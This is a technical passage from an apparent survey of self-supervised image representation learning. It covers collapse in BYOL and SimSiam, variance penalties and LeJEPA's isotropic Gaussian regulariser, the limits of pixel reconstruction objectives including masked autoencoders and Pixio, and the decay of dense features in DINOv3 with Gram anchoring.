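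*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) introduced a simpler method, SimSiam. It uses the same encoder for both views, without a slow average, but keeps the predictor and the stop-gradient. Both teams removed parts of their methods and measured linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, where random guessing gives 0.1%.

| Method | Part removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | None | 72.5% |
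| BYOL | Target network | 0.3% |
| BYOL | Predictor | 0.2% |
| BYOL | Both | 0.1% |
| SimSiam | None | 67.7% |
| SimSiam | Stop-gradient | 0.1% |
| SimSiam | Predictor | 0.1% |

The BYOL runs were three times as long, so the table does not show which method is better. When Chen and He removed the stop-gradient from SimSiam, the loss quickly fell to −1, its minimum, and the outputs became constant. Anyone using training loss to choose between the runs with and without the stop-gradient would therefore have chosen the useless encoder.

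A network can have low accuracy without having collapsed. SimSiam reached only 1.5% accuracy when its predictor was fixed at its random starting weights, but the loss stayed high, so training had failed to converge rather than collapsed. Removing batch normalisation from the projector and predictor lowered accuracy to 34.6%, also without causing collapse.

BYOL also works without its slow average. Grill and colleagues reached 66.5% accuracy this way by making the predictor learn faster, which suggests that the average helps mainly by keeping the predictor close to optimal.

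Training without negatives may also reduce feature suppression. When random crops were the only difference between views, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 40.3%, while BYOL's fell from 72.5% to 59.4%. Grill and colleagues suggest that BYOL is less likely to rely on colour alone because its online network can better predict the target network's output if it keeps all the information in that output.

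### Why stop-gradient training escapes collapse

Grill and colleagues' argument assumes that the predictor is always optimal. Suppose the target network outputs 1 for the fox and −1 for the hare. If the online network gives both animals the same output, the best prediction is 0, and the squared error is 1. If it gives them different outputs, the predictor can match both targets. In general, the loss is the variance that remains in the target output $z'$ once the online output $z$ is known, and discarding information from $z$ can never reduce it. Making the targets constant would reduce it, but the stop-gradient prevents the loss gradient from changing the targets.

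The argument leaves out the scaling of vectors to length one. It also does not rule out collapse, because if the targets are already constant, no error is left to reduce. The team only hypothesised that training would move away from such a state.

A calculation with a tiny linear model shows what each part does. Let each view be a shared signal of variance 1 plus independent noise of variance $s$. The encoder multiplies its input by $w$, the predictor multiplies the result by $p$, and the loss is half the squared error. Gradient descent in small steps then gives:

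| Training | Change in $w$ |
|---|---|
| With predictor and stop-gradient | $pw\,[1-(1+s)p]$ |
| Without predictor | $-sw$ |
| Without stop-gradient | $-w\,[(1+s)(1+p^2)-2p]$ |

Removing either the predictor or the stop-gradient always makes $w$ shrink towards zero, which is collapse. With both in place, $p$ changes at the rate $w^2[1-(1+s)p]$, and $w$ stops changing when $p$ reaches its best value, $1/(1+s)$. The model therefore reproduces the ablations. But $w$ can still end at zero, depending on where $p$ and $w$ start. If $s=1$ and both start at 1, both end at 0.5. If $p$ starts at 1 but $w$ starts at 0.5, $w$ shrinks to zero before $p$ can reach its best value.

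In a larger network the predictor is a matrix, and this calculation applies to each direction separately only if the predictor's main directions align with those of the encoder's outputs. According to Jing and colleagues, *Understanding self-supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (2021) found that this alignment is essential to avoiding complete collapse.

Chen and He proposed that SimSiam alternates between two problems, much as the clustering method k-means does. One step fits the encoder to a stored vector for each image, and the other updates the stored vectors. They suggested that the predictor compensates for computing each stored vector from one random view of the image instead of averaging over many. As evidence, they kept a running average for each image and reached 55.0% accuracy with no predictor. They acknowledge that this does not explain why collapse does not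 occur. They guess that a randomly initialised network rarely starts with a constant output, and that alternating updates make one hard to reach from there.

### Penalties on the spread of vectors

VICReg and Barlow Twins change the loss so that a constant encoder no longer minimises it. For a batch of $N$ vectors with $d$ coordinates, VICReg combines three terms:

$$\frac1N\sum_i\|z_i-z_i'\|^2,\qquad \frac1d\sum_j\max\!\left(0,\,1-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z^j)+\epsilon}\right),\qquad \frac1d\sum_{i\ne j}C_{ij}^2.$$

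*VICReg* (2021) uses a loss with three terms. The first rewards agreement between views, the second penalises any coordinate whose standard deviation over the batch is below 1, and the third penalises coordinates that vary together. Because *VICReg* adds 0.0001 to the variance before taking the square root, a constant encoder incurs a variance penalty of 0.99 for each view. An encoder whose second coordinate copies its first could avoid the variance penalty but would incur a covariance penalty.

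*BarlowRL* (2023), which applies Barlow Twins to reinforcement learning, gives the method's loss as

$$\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}C_{ij}^2,$$

where $C_{ij}$ is now the correlation between coordinate $i$ of one view and coordinate $j$ of the other. As *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) points out, VICReg instead measures variance within each view, so only its agreement term connects the two views.

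These penalties add to the proxy the assumption that a useful representation's coordinates all vary and are uncorrelated. They detect only linear redundancy. If a coordinate $x$ is distributed symmetrically around zero, $x$ and $x^2$ are uncorrelated, even though $x^2$ adds no information.

### LeJEPA's case for Gaussian features

In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue that an encoder's vectors should follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction, if nobody knows the later tasks. Their reason is that this distribution minimises the worst-case error over those tasks.

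Their argument for linear probes compares two encoders that hold the same features and have the same total variance. One spreads that variance equally over all directions, and the other spreads it unequally. A probe needs large weights to read a direction with little variance. If the probe's training penalises large weights, there is always some task for which the unequal encoder gives a more biased probe. Without that penalty, the unequal encoder's probe weights vary more from one training set to another. With two directions, the total variance of the weights is proportional to $1/1+1/1=2$ if both directions have variance 1, and to $1/1.8+1/0.2\approx5.6$ if their variances are 1.8 and 0.2. This extra variance matters less than it seems to, because without a penalty the two probes make the same predictions.

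Equal spread alone does not require a Gaussian. The argument for a Gaussian concerns methods that predict by averaging the labels of nearby points. These methods give biased answers if the points are unevenly distributed around the one being predicted. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for a fixed amount of spread and under smoothness conditions, the isotropic Gaussian uniquely minimises the main part of this bias for a nearest-neighbour method. For kernel methods, which weight nearby points by distance, the isotropic Gaussian minimises an upper bound on the bias.

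Their regulariser, SIGReg, relies on the fact that two distributions are the same if they look the same when projected onto every possible line. It picks random directions $a$, projects the batch onto each, and measures the difference from a standard normal distribution by

$$N\int\left|\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}e^{it\,a^\top z_n}-e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 w(t)\,dt,$$

where $w$ is a weighting function. The sum is the batch's characteristic function, a transform that identifies a distribution, and $e^{-t^2/2}$ is that of the standard normal. For a constant encoder, the sum has size 1 at every $t$, so the penalty is large. LeJEPA's loss is $\lambda$ times SIGReg plus $1-\lambda$ times a term for agreement between views, with a recommended $\lambda$ of 0.05.

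If SIGReg compared only the mean and standard deviation of each projection, it would become VICReg in the limit of many directions. Balestriero and LeCun object that such a test misses some degenerate shapes. For example, points that all lie on the two lines of an X can have uncorrelated coordinates that are each normally distributed.

LeJEPA trains without negatives, a predictor or a stop-gradient. About 50 network designs trained with it on ten ImageNet classes all reached 91.5% to 95% accuracy. On full ImageNet, a large vision transformer reached 79%. Networks trained only on the 11,000 training images of Galaxy10, a set of galaxy photographs, classified galaxies better than the general-purpose image models DINOv2 and DINOv3. Balestriero and LeCun report that LeJEPA's loss predicts later accuracy well.

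The comparison with I-JEPA, an earlier method from the same family, is less clear. A LeJEPA encoder with half as many weights and a third as much training averaged 79.5% accuracy over eight datasets when the probe used all the labels, against 78.5% for I-JEPA. With one labelled image per class, it averaged 29.6%, against 30.2% for I-JEPA. An improved version of I-JEPA did better than this encoder in both cases.

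### The dispute over isotropy

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, argue that SIGReg fails to produce the isotropic Gaussian distribution it is meant to produce, and that this distribution is the wrong target. They constructed batches of 256 vectors with 64 coordinates, confined each batch to 48 dimensions, and adjusted the vectors to minimise SIGReg. The statistical test behind SIGReg accepted every batch as isotropic Gaussian. It also accepted 90% of batches confined to 32 dimensions.

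Using more random directions did not help. In a collapsed distribution with $r$ equally used dimensions out of $d$, the spread differs between directions, with a variance of

$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}.$$

For $d=64$ and $r=48$, this is 0.010. Random sampling alone produces a variance of about $2/N$ in the measured spread, which is 0.008 for a batch of 256, so the collapse is hard to distinguish from noise. For a batch of 1,024, that variance is only 0.002, and the test rejected the collapsed batches.

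Accepting one bad batch need not ruin training, because training averages over thousands of batches. But Das and Chaudhari also measured a trained encoder and found that SIGReg had spread its vectors out, but less than intended. They used the participation ratio, $(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors, to measure the effective number of dimensions in use. The ratio would be 64 for the intended distribution. Under SIGReg it rose from 22.6 after 40 passes through the data to about 40 after 200.

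Their objection to the isotropic Gaussian target itself starts from the agreement term. If all views of an image have vectors of the same length $\rho_i$, this term is proportional to $\sum_i\rho_i^2D_i$, where $D_i$ measures how much the views disagree in direction. Suppose two images have disagreements of 1 and 4, and the available squared lengths are also 1 and 4. Giving the longer vector to the image with less disagreement makes the sum 8, while the reverse makes it 17. Training therefore favours short vectors for images whose views disagree. These tend to be ambiguous images between classes, so length comes to depend on direction, whereas the two are independent in an isotropic Gaussian.

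Das and Chaudhari tested whether this dependence is useful by replacing SIGReg with separate penalties on lengths, directions and the dependence between the two. They trained encoders on 100 ImageNet classes.

| Regulariser | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92% |
| Lengths, directions and independence | 79.98% |
| Lengths and directions only | 81.00% |

The middle row partly supports LeJEPA, because the result improved when its target was enforced more effectively. The result improved further when the independence requirement was dropped, which is evidence against the full Gaussian target. A vector's length also carries useful information. In an encoder trained with PolarReg, a refined version of the last regulariser, the probe was 76.7% accurate on all ImageNet validation images but 91.8% on the tenth with the longest vectors.

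Das and Chaudhari also object that isotropic features are best only in the worst case over all tasks, whereas natural tasks have structure that unequal features might suit better. This is a fair limit on the theorem, but their experiments hardly test whether unequal features do better, because PolarReg also aims for nearly equal spread in every direction. They prove that if lengths and directions follow PolarReg's target distributions, the mean square of the vectors along any direction is within $2/\sqrt d$ of 1, which for 256 coordinates means between 0.875 and 1.125. In practice, the disagreement is mostly about whether a vector's length may depend on its direction.

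On full ImageNet, a large vision transformer trained with PolarReg reached 77.2% after 100 passes through the data, compared with 75.6% for LeJEPA. A smaller one trained with PolarReg reached 76.7% after 400 passes, below DINO at 78.2% and iBOT at 79.8%. Das and Chaudhari describe these two older methods as relying on heuristics to avoid collapse.

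## Pixel reconstruction and the features it favours

An encoder that gives every photograph the same vector does badly at reconstruction, because the decoder has to produce the same picture every time. Reconstruction objectives therefore avoid complete collapse without negatives, predictors or penalties. However, they reward an encoder for capturing the features that explain most of the variation in pixel values, which may have little to do with what a picture shows.

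The basic reconstruction model is the autoencoder. Its encoder $f$ compresses an input $x$ into a vector, and its decoder $g$ is trained to reconstruct the input from that vector. The loss is usually the squared error, $\mathbb{E}\,\|x-g(f(x))\|^2$. The vector normally holds fewer numbers than the input, since otherwise the network could copy the input.

### Why squared error favours high variance

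Suppose a camera takes photographs with only three pixels. The first pixel shows the sky, whose brightness has a mean of 0 and a variance of 3. The other two show an animal, and both equal 1 for a fox and −1 for a hare. Foxes and hares are equally common, and the sky's brightness is independent of which animal appears. The autoencoder can store one number per photograph.

| What the number records | Share of pixel variance | Remaining squared error | Accuracy at fox or hare |
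|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 60% | 2 | 50% |
| Animal | 40% | 3 | 100% |

The autoencoder stores the sky, and a classifier that uses its code can only guess at the animal.

Linear autoencoders always choose this way. As Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) recall in *From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, Baldi and Hornik showed that the best linear autoencoder performs principal component analysis. This method finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. If the variances along these directions are $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, the lowest error with $k$ numbers is

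$$\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i,$$

and an encoder reaches it only by keeping the $k$ directions with the most variance. Labels appear nowhere in the calculation, so a class that depends on direction $k+1$ is lost.

### What the high-variance directions contain

In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024), who later proposed LeJEPA, tested how much this matters for real photographs. They calculated the principal components of several image sets, removed some of the components from every picture, and trained a classifier with labels on what was left. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the top components with 90% of the pixel variance supported 45% accuracy. A bottom group with only 20% of the variance supported 55%. (The percentages add up to more than 100 because the two groups overlap.)

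The experiment shows that pixel variance is a poor guide to how much a classifier can learn. However, the comparison is slightly unfair to the top components. Variance in natural images is concentrated in a few components, so the bottom group contains many more of them than the top group. The experiment therefore does not show that a typical bottom component is more informative than a typical top one.

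The mismatch depends on the images. Balestriero and LeCun also calculated how well the best linear code of each size supports linear classification. For images without backgrounds, a code with a fifth as many numbers as the input already did well. For TinyImageNet, the match improved only in proportion to the size of the code. Backgrounds, higher resolution and finer classes made the match worse.

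A large enough autoencoder can keep the low-variance directions too, but it learns them late. How fast the error along a direction falls depends on the variance in that direction, and variance in natural images decays exponentially from one component to the next. When Balestriero and LeCun tracked deep autoencoders during training, the networks learned the highest-variance components first and the ones most useful for classification last, long after the reconstructions looked good. This may explain why reconstruction methods need so much training. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, linear-probe accuracy was still rising after 1,600 passes through ImageNet, while a contrastive method, MoCo v3, had levelled off after 300.

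### Equal scores for different codes

Since the useful directions contribute so little to the error, two autoencoders can have the same error and differ greatly in usefulness. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. One of each pair learned only to reconstruct, while the other also received labels through a classifier attached to its code. Their reconstruction errors were the same on training and test images, but accuracy at a given error ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The reconstruction loss therefore could not be used to pick the better encoder. Because the better encoders had help from labels, the experiment does not show that reconstruction alone would find them.

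Variational autoencoders have a similar problem for a different reason. Their encoder gives each input a probability distribution over codes, $e(z\mid x)$, and their decoder gives a distribution over inputs for each code, $d(x\mid z)$. A third distribution, $m(z)$, supplies codes for generating new pictures. Training maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, which is a lower bound on the average log-probability that the model gives to the data. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, split it into two parts:

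$$-\text{ELBO}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\log d(x\mid z)]}_{\text{distortion } D}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e(z\mid x)}{m(z)}\right]}_{\text{rate } R}.$$

Distortion measures how poorly the decoder recovers the input from the code, and rate measures how much it costs to transmit the code. The two also bracket the mutual information between input and code:

$$H-D\ \le\ I(X;Z)\ \le\ R,$$

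where $H$ is the entropy of the data.

The bound depends only on the sum of rate and distortion. The suit of a random card, for example, has an entropy of 2 bits. If the code records the suit, the rate is 2 bits and the distortion is zero. If the code is empty and the decoder gives each suit a probability of 1/4, the rate is zero and the distortion is 2 bits. Both models have a perfect score, but only the first model's code contains any information about the suit. With images, an empty code can score well if the decoder is powerful enough to model them by itself, such as by generating each pixel from the ones before it.

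Alemi and colleagues trained one such architecture on handwritten digits, each time minimising $D+\beta R$ with a different weight $\beta$. Ordinary training uses $\beta=1$.

| $\beta$ | Rate (nats) | Distortion (nats) | ELBO | What the code retains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | −80.6 | Nothing |
| 1.00 | 6.2 | 74.1 | −80.3 | Digit and stroke width |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | −128 | Digit and details of style |
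| 0.10 | 156 | 4.8 | −161 | Nearly every pixel |

The bounds of the first two models differ by only 0.3 nats. The first model reconstructed an 8 as a 3, because its decoder ignored the code and generated a convincing but unrelated digit. The last model reconstructed its inputs almost perfectly but had the worst bound and generated poor images.

The team proposes lowering $\beta$ or training for a chosen rate. In a small artificial problem, the data came from a hidden two-valued variable that shared 0.5 nats of information with each observation. Ordinary training matched the data perfectly, but its code held only 0.0002 nats. Training for a rate of 0.5 matched the data equally well and recovered the hidden variable. However, somebody has to choose the rate, and on richer data the rate fixes only how much information the code holds, not which information.

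### How masking changes the preferred features

The masked autoencoder keeps the squared pixel error but counts it only over patches hidden from the encoder. The standard version cuts a photograph into 196 patches and hides a random 75% of them. The encoder turns the remaining 49 into vectors, and the decoder receives these vectors with a shared placeholder at each hidden position.

The three-pixel camera shows why hiding pixels can help. Suppose we set each pixel to zero with probability 3/4 and train a linear autoencoder to restore all three from one number. The total variance is 5. A code for the sky helps only in the quarter of cases where the sky pixel is visible, which lowers the error by 0.75 to 4.25. A code for the animal can add up the two animal pixels, so either one helps to restore both. With the best decoder, this lowers the error by 0.8 to 4.20, so the autoencoder now stores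 the animal instead of the sky. This happens whenever the probability of hiding each pixel is above two thirds. If the loss counts only hidden pixels, as in the standard version, storing the sky gains nothing, because no other pixel predicts it.

Bisulco and colleagues solved the general linear case. For a data matrix $X$, an encoder $A$, a decoder $B$ and a probability $m$ of hiding each patch, the loss over all patches equals

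$$\|X-(1-m)XAB\|^2+m(1-m)\,\|GAB\|^2.$$

The first term is ordinary reconstruction. The matrix $G$ in the second term depends only on how pixels vary together within a patch, so this term penalises reliance on variation confined to one patch, however large that variation is. Masking therefore favours features that several patches share. The team suggests that this suits perception because many perceptual tasks depend on information repeated across patches. For example, a fox usually appears in more than one patch. If pixels are correlated only within patches, the masked and ordinary linear autoencoders have the same solution.

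Other kinds of damage to the input need not help. Adding independent Gaussian noise of variance $s$ to every pixel also prevents plain copying, but Balestriero and LeCun prove that it leaves the choice of features unchanged in the linear case. The best encoder then ranks each principal direction by

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda+s}.$$

This expression rises with $\lambda$ at every noise level, so noise never changes the order of the directions. For the three-pixel camera and $s=1$, the sky scores 2.25 and the animal 1.33. Noise shrinks the directions by different amounts, but a linear classifier can undo that.

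For masking, their formula shows that the order can change, but finding out whether the change is an improvement requires a calculation on particular data. It was an improvement on CIFAR-100, but on a set of handwritten Arabic digits, where reconstruction and classification already agreed well, masking anything larger than single pixels did harm. The best patch size also varied between datasets. Without labels, the method can show that a kind of noise will have no effect, but not whether an effect will be good.

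The choice of mask also matters in experiments with full-size networks. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, linear-probe accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 73.5% depending on how much of the picture the researchers hid. The mask's pattern also had a large effect, even when they always hid 75% of the picture.

| Hidden patches | Training loss | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
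| Random | Middle | 73.5% | 84.9% |
| Regular grid, one patch in four visible | Lowest | 66.0% | 84.0% |
| Large blocks | Highest | 63.9% | 82.8% |

The grid mask produced the sharpest reconstructions because every hidden patch has a visible neighbour to copy from. Anyone who chose a mask by its loss or by how the reconstructions looked would have picked the grid over the better random mask.

Two changes to the target had small effects consistent with the variance argument. Compared with the original target, predicting only the 96 largest principal components of each patch lowered linear-probe accuracy to 72.3%, while normalising each patch's brightness and contrast, which removes much of the easy variance, raised it to 73.9%.

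### Changing the comparison or the route

If squared pixel error is the problem, a loss closer to human judgements of similarity should help. Tukra, Hoffman and Chatfield (2022), in *Improving Visual Representation Learning through Perceptual Understanding*, added a second network that learns to tell real pictures from reconstructed ones. The loss compares each picture with its reconstruction using that network's internal features as well as the pixels. Together with changes to the architecture, this raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 67.8% to 78.1%, about level with DINO's 78.2%, and pixel error also fell. Each pass through the data took about four times as long, but training the original method for three times as many passes brought no significant gain.

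*Masked Swingers* (Fuller, Lowe and colleagues, 2026) keeps the pixel loss but changes what the decoder receives. A masked autoencoder has a class token, an extra vector that the encoder processes with the patches and that can summarise the whole picture. The method makes two differently altered and masked views of a photograph and swaps their class tokens before decoding. Each token then has to help restore the other view, so it is useful only if it describes what the two views have in common. On ten kinds of task with a frozen encoder, the method beat the published masked autoencoder by an average of 10.7 points. In a controlled comparison, it recognised handwritten characters from a single example 83% of the time, against 48% for ordinary masking. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet did not improve, with 63.9% for the better of two variants and 65.0% for ordinary masking.

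### Pixio

The strongest case for pixel reconstruction is Pixio, a masked autoencoder from Meta and the University of Hong Kong. In *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with 5.4 billion weights on two billion web images, then trained smaller encoders to imitate it. They compared one of these smaller encoders, with 631 million weights, to an 841-million-weight version of DINOv3, a leading encoder trained by comparing vectors instead of pixels.

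| Test | Original masked autoencoder | DINOv3 | Pixio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor depth, error (lower is better) | 0.465 | 0.320 | 0.268 |
| Camera position from two indoor views, score | 65.6 | 68.5 | 80.5 |
| Labelling every pixel, everyday scenes, score | 37.6 | 52.3 | 53.6 |
| Labelling every pixel, satellite images, score | 50.2 | 55.3 | 54.7 |
| Depth on unfamiliar driving scenes, error | 0.090 | 0.081 | 0.083 |
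| Depth on an unfamiliar animated film, error | 0.650 | 0.393 | 0.535 |

Pixio also averaged 78.4 on four sets of robot-control tasks, against 75.3 for DINOv3. It is clearly ahead of DINOv3 on indoor geometry, roughly level on labelling pixels, and behind on some unfamiliar scenes. These results rule out the strong version of the variance argument, that pixel error can't train a competitive encoder. They are compatible with the weaker version, that an autoencoder with enough capacity and training eventually learns the useful features, as Balestriero and LeCun expected.

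Data alone did not close the gap. When both designs were trained on the same two billion images, the original reached 37.9% on ImageNet when classifying photographs by their nearest neighbours, while Pixio's reached 59.5%. To separate the effects of the design changes, Yang and colleagues also trained on ImageNet-21K, a set of 13 million images. Each row below adds a change to the row above.

| Design | ImageNet, nearest neighbours | Indoor depth error | Labelling every pixel |
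|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.3% | 0.431 | 35.8 |
| Decoder with 32 layers instead of 8 | 55.8% | 0.410 | 40.4 |
| Hiding patches in groups of 2×2 | 63.3% | 0.358 | 44.5 |
| Four class tokens instead of one | 75.1% | 0.360 | 44.8 |

In the original model, the best features for labelling pixels were in layer 20 of the encoder's 32, where they scored 38.4, compared with 35.1 in the last layer. The final layers were apparently doing part of the decoder's work of producing pixels. A deeper decoder can do that work itself, and in Pixio the encoder's last layer is nearly as good as its best one. But a decoder can also be too powerful. With a wider decoder, nearest-neighbour accuracy fell from 58.3% at 16 layers to 32.0% at 48. Yang and colleagues think an overly powerful decoder leaves the encoder with too little to do, much as powerful decoders in variational autoencoders make the code unnecessary.

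Hiding larger groups of patches makes it harder for the model to copy from visible neighbours, and this change produced most of the gain in depth estimation. Groups of 8×8 gave poor results because the missing areas became unpredictable. Almost all of the benefit from the extra class tokens was in classification, perhaps because one token can't hold everything about a scene.

The team also used the pixel loss to choose its data, favouring images that an earlier model reconstructed badly. This reduced the number of plain product photographs. But pages of text are also hard to reconstruct and show little of the visual world, so the team used a separate filter to remove images with little variety of colour. Together, the two steps lowered indoor depth error from 0.351 to 0.321.

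### Where a gap remains

Pixio still trails DINOv3 in linear probing on ImageNet, but fine-tuning the last layer of each encoder narrows the gap considerably. Pixio therefore encodes some of the information in a form that a linear classifier can't use. Similarly, fine-tuning one of the original masked autoencoder's 24 layers raised its accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%.

Yang and colleagues note that ImageNet photographs make up a tenth of DINOv3's training data, while they did not deliberately include any in Pixio's. Their tests suggest that this matters, because Pixio's design reached 77.2% nearest-neighbour accuracy when they trained it on ImageNet alone, compared with 59.5% when they trained it on web images. The web images did, however, give better depth estimates.

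Familiarity with ImageNet probably isn't the whole explanation. In *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*, Englert and Dubbelman (2026) trained several methods on frames from the same videos, using the same encoder and 80,000 updates for each. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, reached 62.2% on ImageNet, against 42.7% for a masked autoencoder. It was also better at estimating depth and labelling pixels. The masked autoencoder was far better at estimating how a camera had rotated between frames, with 86.2% accuracy against 45.2%, and somewhat better at tracking points. This is probably because DINOv2 learns to give similar vectors to different crops of a picture, which discourages it from recording exactly where things are.

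The short schedule puts reconstruction at a disadvantage if it learns the useful features last, and the study used the original design without Pixio's changes. The results are therefore better evidence of how quickly each objective produces semantic features than of how good those features can become. Englert and Dubbelman also trained one encoder on both objectives together. Its ImageNet accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 62.2% for DINOv2 alone, and it did slightly better on all three pixel-labelling tests and on indoor depth, but not on depth in driving scenes.

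## Image features that improve and decay in the same training run

The image encoders DINOv2 and DINOv3 produce one vector for the whole image and one for each patch. Classification uses the whole-image vector, while segmentation (labelling every pixel) and depth estimation use the patch vectors, known as dense features. In a long training run, the whole-image vector can keep improving while the dense features get worse.

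### The DINO and iBOT losses

Both encoders train mainly on two losses, DINO for whole images and iBOT for patches. Each loss compares the outputs of a student network and a teacher network of the same design. As in BYOL, the teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's, and the loss directly updates only the student.

For the DINO loss, a program cuts large and small crops from one photograph. The teacher processes only the large crops, and the student processes all of them. Each network turns its class token, the vector that summarises the crop, into probabilities over many thousands of categories. Nobody defines these categories, which take shape during training. The student has to predict the teacher's probabilities for a different crop of the same photograph. If the teacher gives category $k$ a probability $q_k$ and the student gives it $p_k$, the loss is

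$$-\sum_k q_k\log p_k.$$

If the teacher assigns probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to three categories and the student assigns (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the loss is 0.84 nats. It falls to 0.64 if the student matches the teacher. A small crop of a fox's tail therefore has to produce the same output as a crop showing most of the fox, which favours information that the crops share. To prevent collapse, the method rescales the teacher's outputs so that a batch uses all the categories about equally.

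The iBOT loss applies the same formula to single patches. The program hides some patches of a large crop from the student but shows the teacher the whole crop. The student is trained to predict the teacher's probabilities for each hidden patch. These targets change throughout training because the teacher network does, unlike the fixed pixels that a masked autoencoder predicts.

### Falling segmentation scores in DINOv3

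Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained an encoder with 6.7 billion weights on these two losses, plus a small term that spreads the vectors out. They kept the learning rate constant so that they could train for as long as results improved. Over a million updates, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet kept rising, but segmentation performance on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, began to fall after about 200,000 updates and eventually dropped below its early level. Segmentation began to worsen at about the same point in a smaller encoder with about a billion weights.

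The researchers then picked one patch in a photograph and mapped how similar its vector was to every other patch's. At 200,000 updates, the patches with similar vectors formed a smooth, well-defined region. By 600,000, many unrelated patches also had similar vectors. Meanwhile, the patch vectors became more similar to the class token. Siméoni and colleagues conclude that the patch vectors were becoming less local as the whole-image objective came to dominate. For example, the vector for a patch of snow beside a fox would increasingly represent "picture of a fox".

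The iBOT loss is supposed to prevent this, but its targets come from an average of past students, so if the student's patch vectors drift, the targets follow. Consistent with this, the team saw no such problem when they trained smaller encoders with the finished large model as a fixed teacher. Their smaller size may also have helped, since the team had seen the problem mainly in models with more than 300 million weights.

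### Gram anchoring

The remedy in DINOv3 is to hold the similarities between patches close to those of an earlier copy of the model. Let $X_S$ be a matrix whose rows are the student's patch vectors for one image, each scaled to length one, and let $X_G$ be the same matrix for the earlier copy. The added loss is

$$L_{\text{Gram}}=\left\|X_SX_S^\top-X_GX_G^\top\right\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries. Each product is a Gram matrix, a table of the similarity between every pair of patches.

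Suppose an image has three patches, showing a fox's ear, its tail and some snow. The earlier copy gives both fox patches the vector (1, 0) and the snow (0, 1). Later in training, the snow's vector has drifted to (0.6, 0.8). The two tables are

$$X_GX_G^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad X_SX_S^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0.6\\1&1&0.6\\0.6&0.6&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Four entries differ by 0.6, so the loss is $4\times0.36=1.44$. If all three of the earlier vectors instead turned by the same angle, the table would stay the same and the loss would be zero. The student's vectors can therefore keep changing as long as the similarities between them stay the same.

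Siméoni and colleagues added this loss only after a million updates, and dense results improved within the next 10,000. The table lists results on ImageNet, on ADE20k (a segmentation dataset of varied scenes) and on indoor depth. Segmentation scores here and below measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k segmentation | Indoor depth error |
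|---|---|---|---|
| No anchoring | 88.2% | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Anchor from 200,000 updates | 88.0% | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| The same anchor, shown images at twice the resolution | 88.0% | 55.7 | 0.281 |

Segmentation improved by 5.4 points, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.2. The last 2.1 points of the segmentation gain came from giving the anchor higher-resolution images and then averaging its patch vectors down to the usual number, so the method may do more than recover lost quality. An anchor taken after 100,000 updates worked equally well, but one taken after a million did worse because its patch similarities had already deteriorated.

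Anyone using the method therefore has to know roughly when the decline begins. In *HERO*, Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) applied it to an encoder for microscope images of tumours. They trained the encoder for 450,000 updates and took the anchor from update 200,000, before the encoder's dense features had begun to degrade.

### The same decline in other methods

The decline also occurs in smaller models. Dai, Xu and colleagues (*Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, 2025) trained models on ImageNet with sixteen methods and tested segmentation every ten passes through the data. The methods included contrastive ones, methods without negatives such as BYOL and VICReg, and masked autoencoders. On all four segmentation datasets, the final checkpoint (saved copy of the model) generally did worse than the best earlier one.

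The gaps vary widely. The table compares the final checkpoint's score on Pascal VOC with the score of an earlier checkpoint that the team chose without using labels.

| Method | Final checkpoint | Chosen checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 5.9 | 42.0 |
| DINO | 45.8 | 56.3 |
| I-JEPA | 52.6 | 59.3 |
| iBOT | 64.4 | 66.8 |
| Masked autoencoder | 47.9 | 48.9 |
| VICReg | 52.7 | 53.0 |

If scores fluctuate, the best of many checkpoints will usually beat the last even when the features are not getting worse. A gap of a few tenths of a point, as for VICReg, is therefore weak evidence of decay. The gaps for MoCo v3, DINO and I-JEPA are much too large to explain by fluctuation alone.

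Overfitting to ImageNet does not explain the decline either. When the team trained and tested DINO on the same set of photographs, COCO, its score still fell from a peak of 36.3 to 32.3 by the end of training. The decline also appeared in depth estimation and in tracking objects through video.

Dai and colleagues propose two causes. Patch vectors of different classes may become harder to separate, or the vectors may collapse into fewer dimensions. They attribute DINO's decline to the first and MoCo v3's to the second. Their label-free measure, the Dense representation Structure Estimator, covers both:

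$$\text{DSE}=M_{\text{inter}}-M_{\text{intra}}+\lambda M_{\text{dim}}.$$

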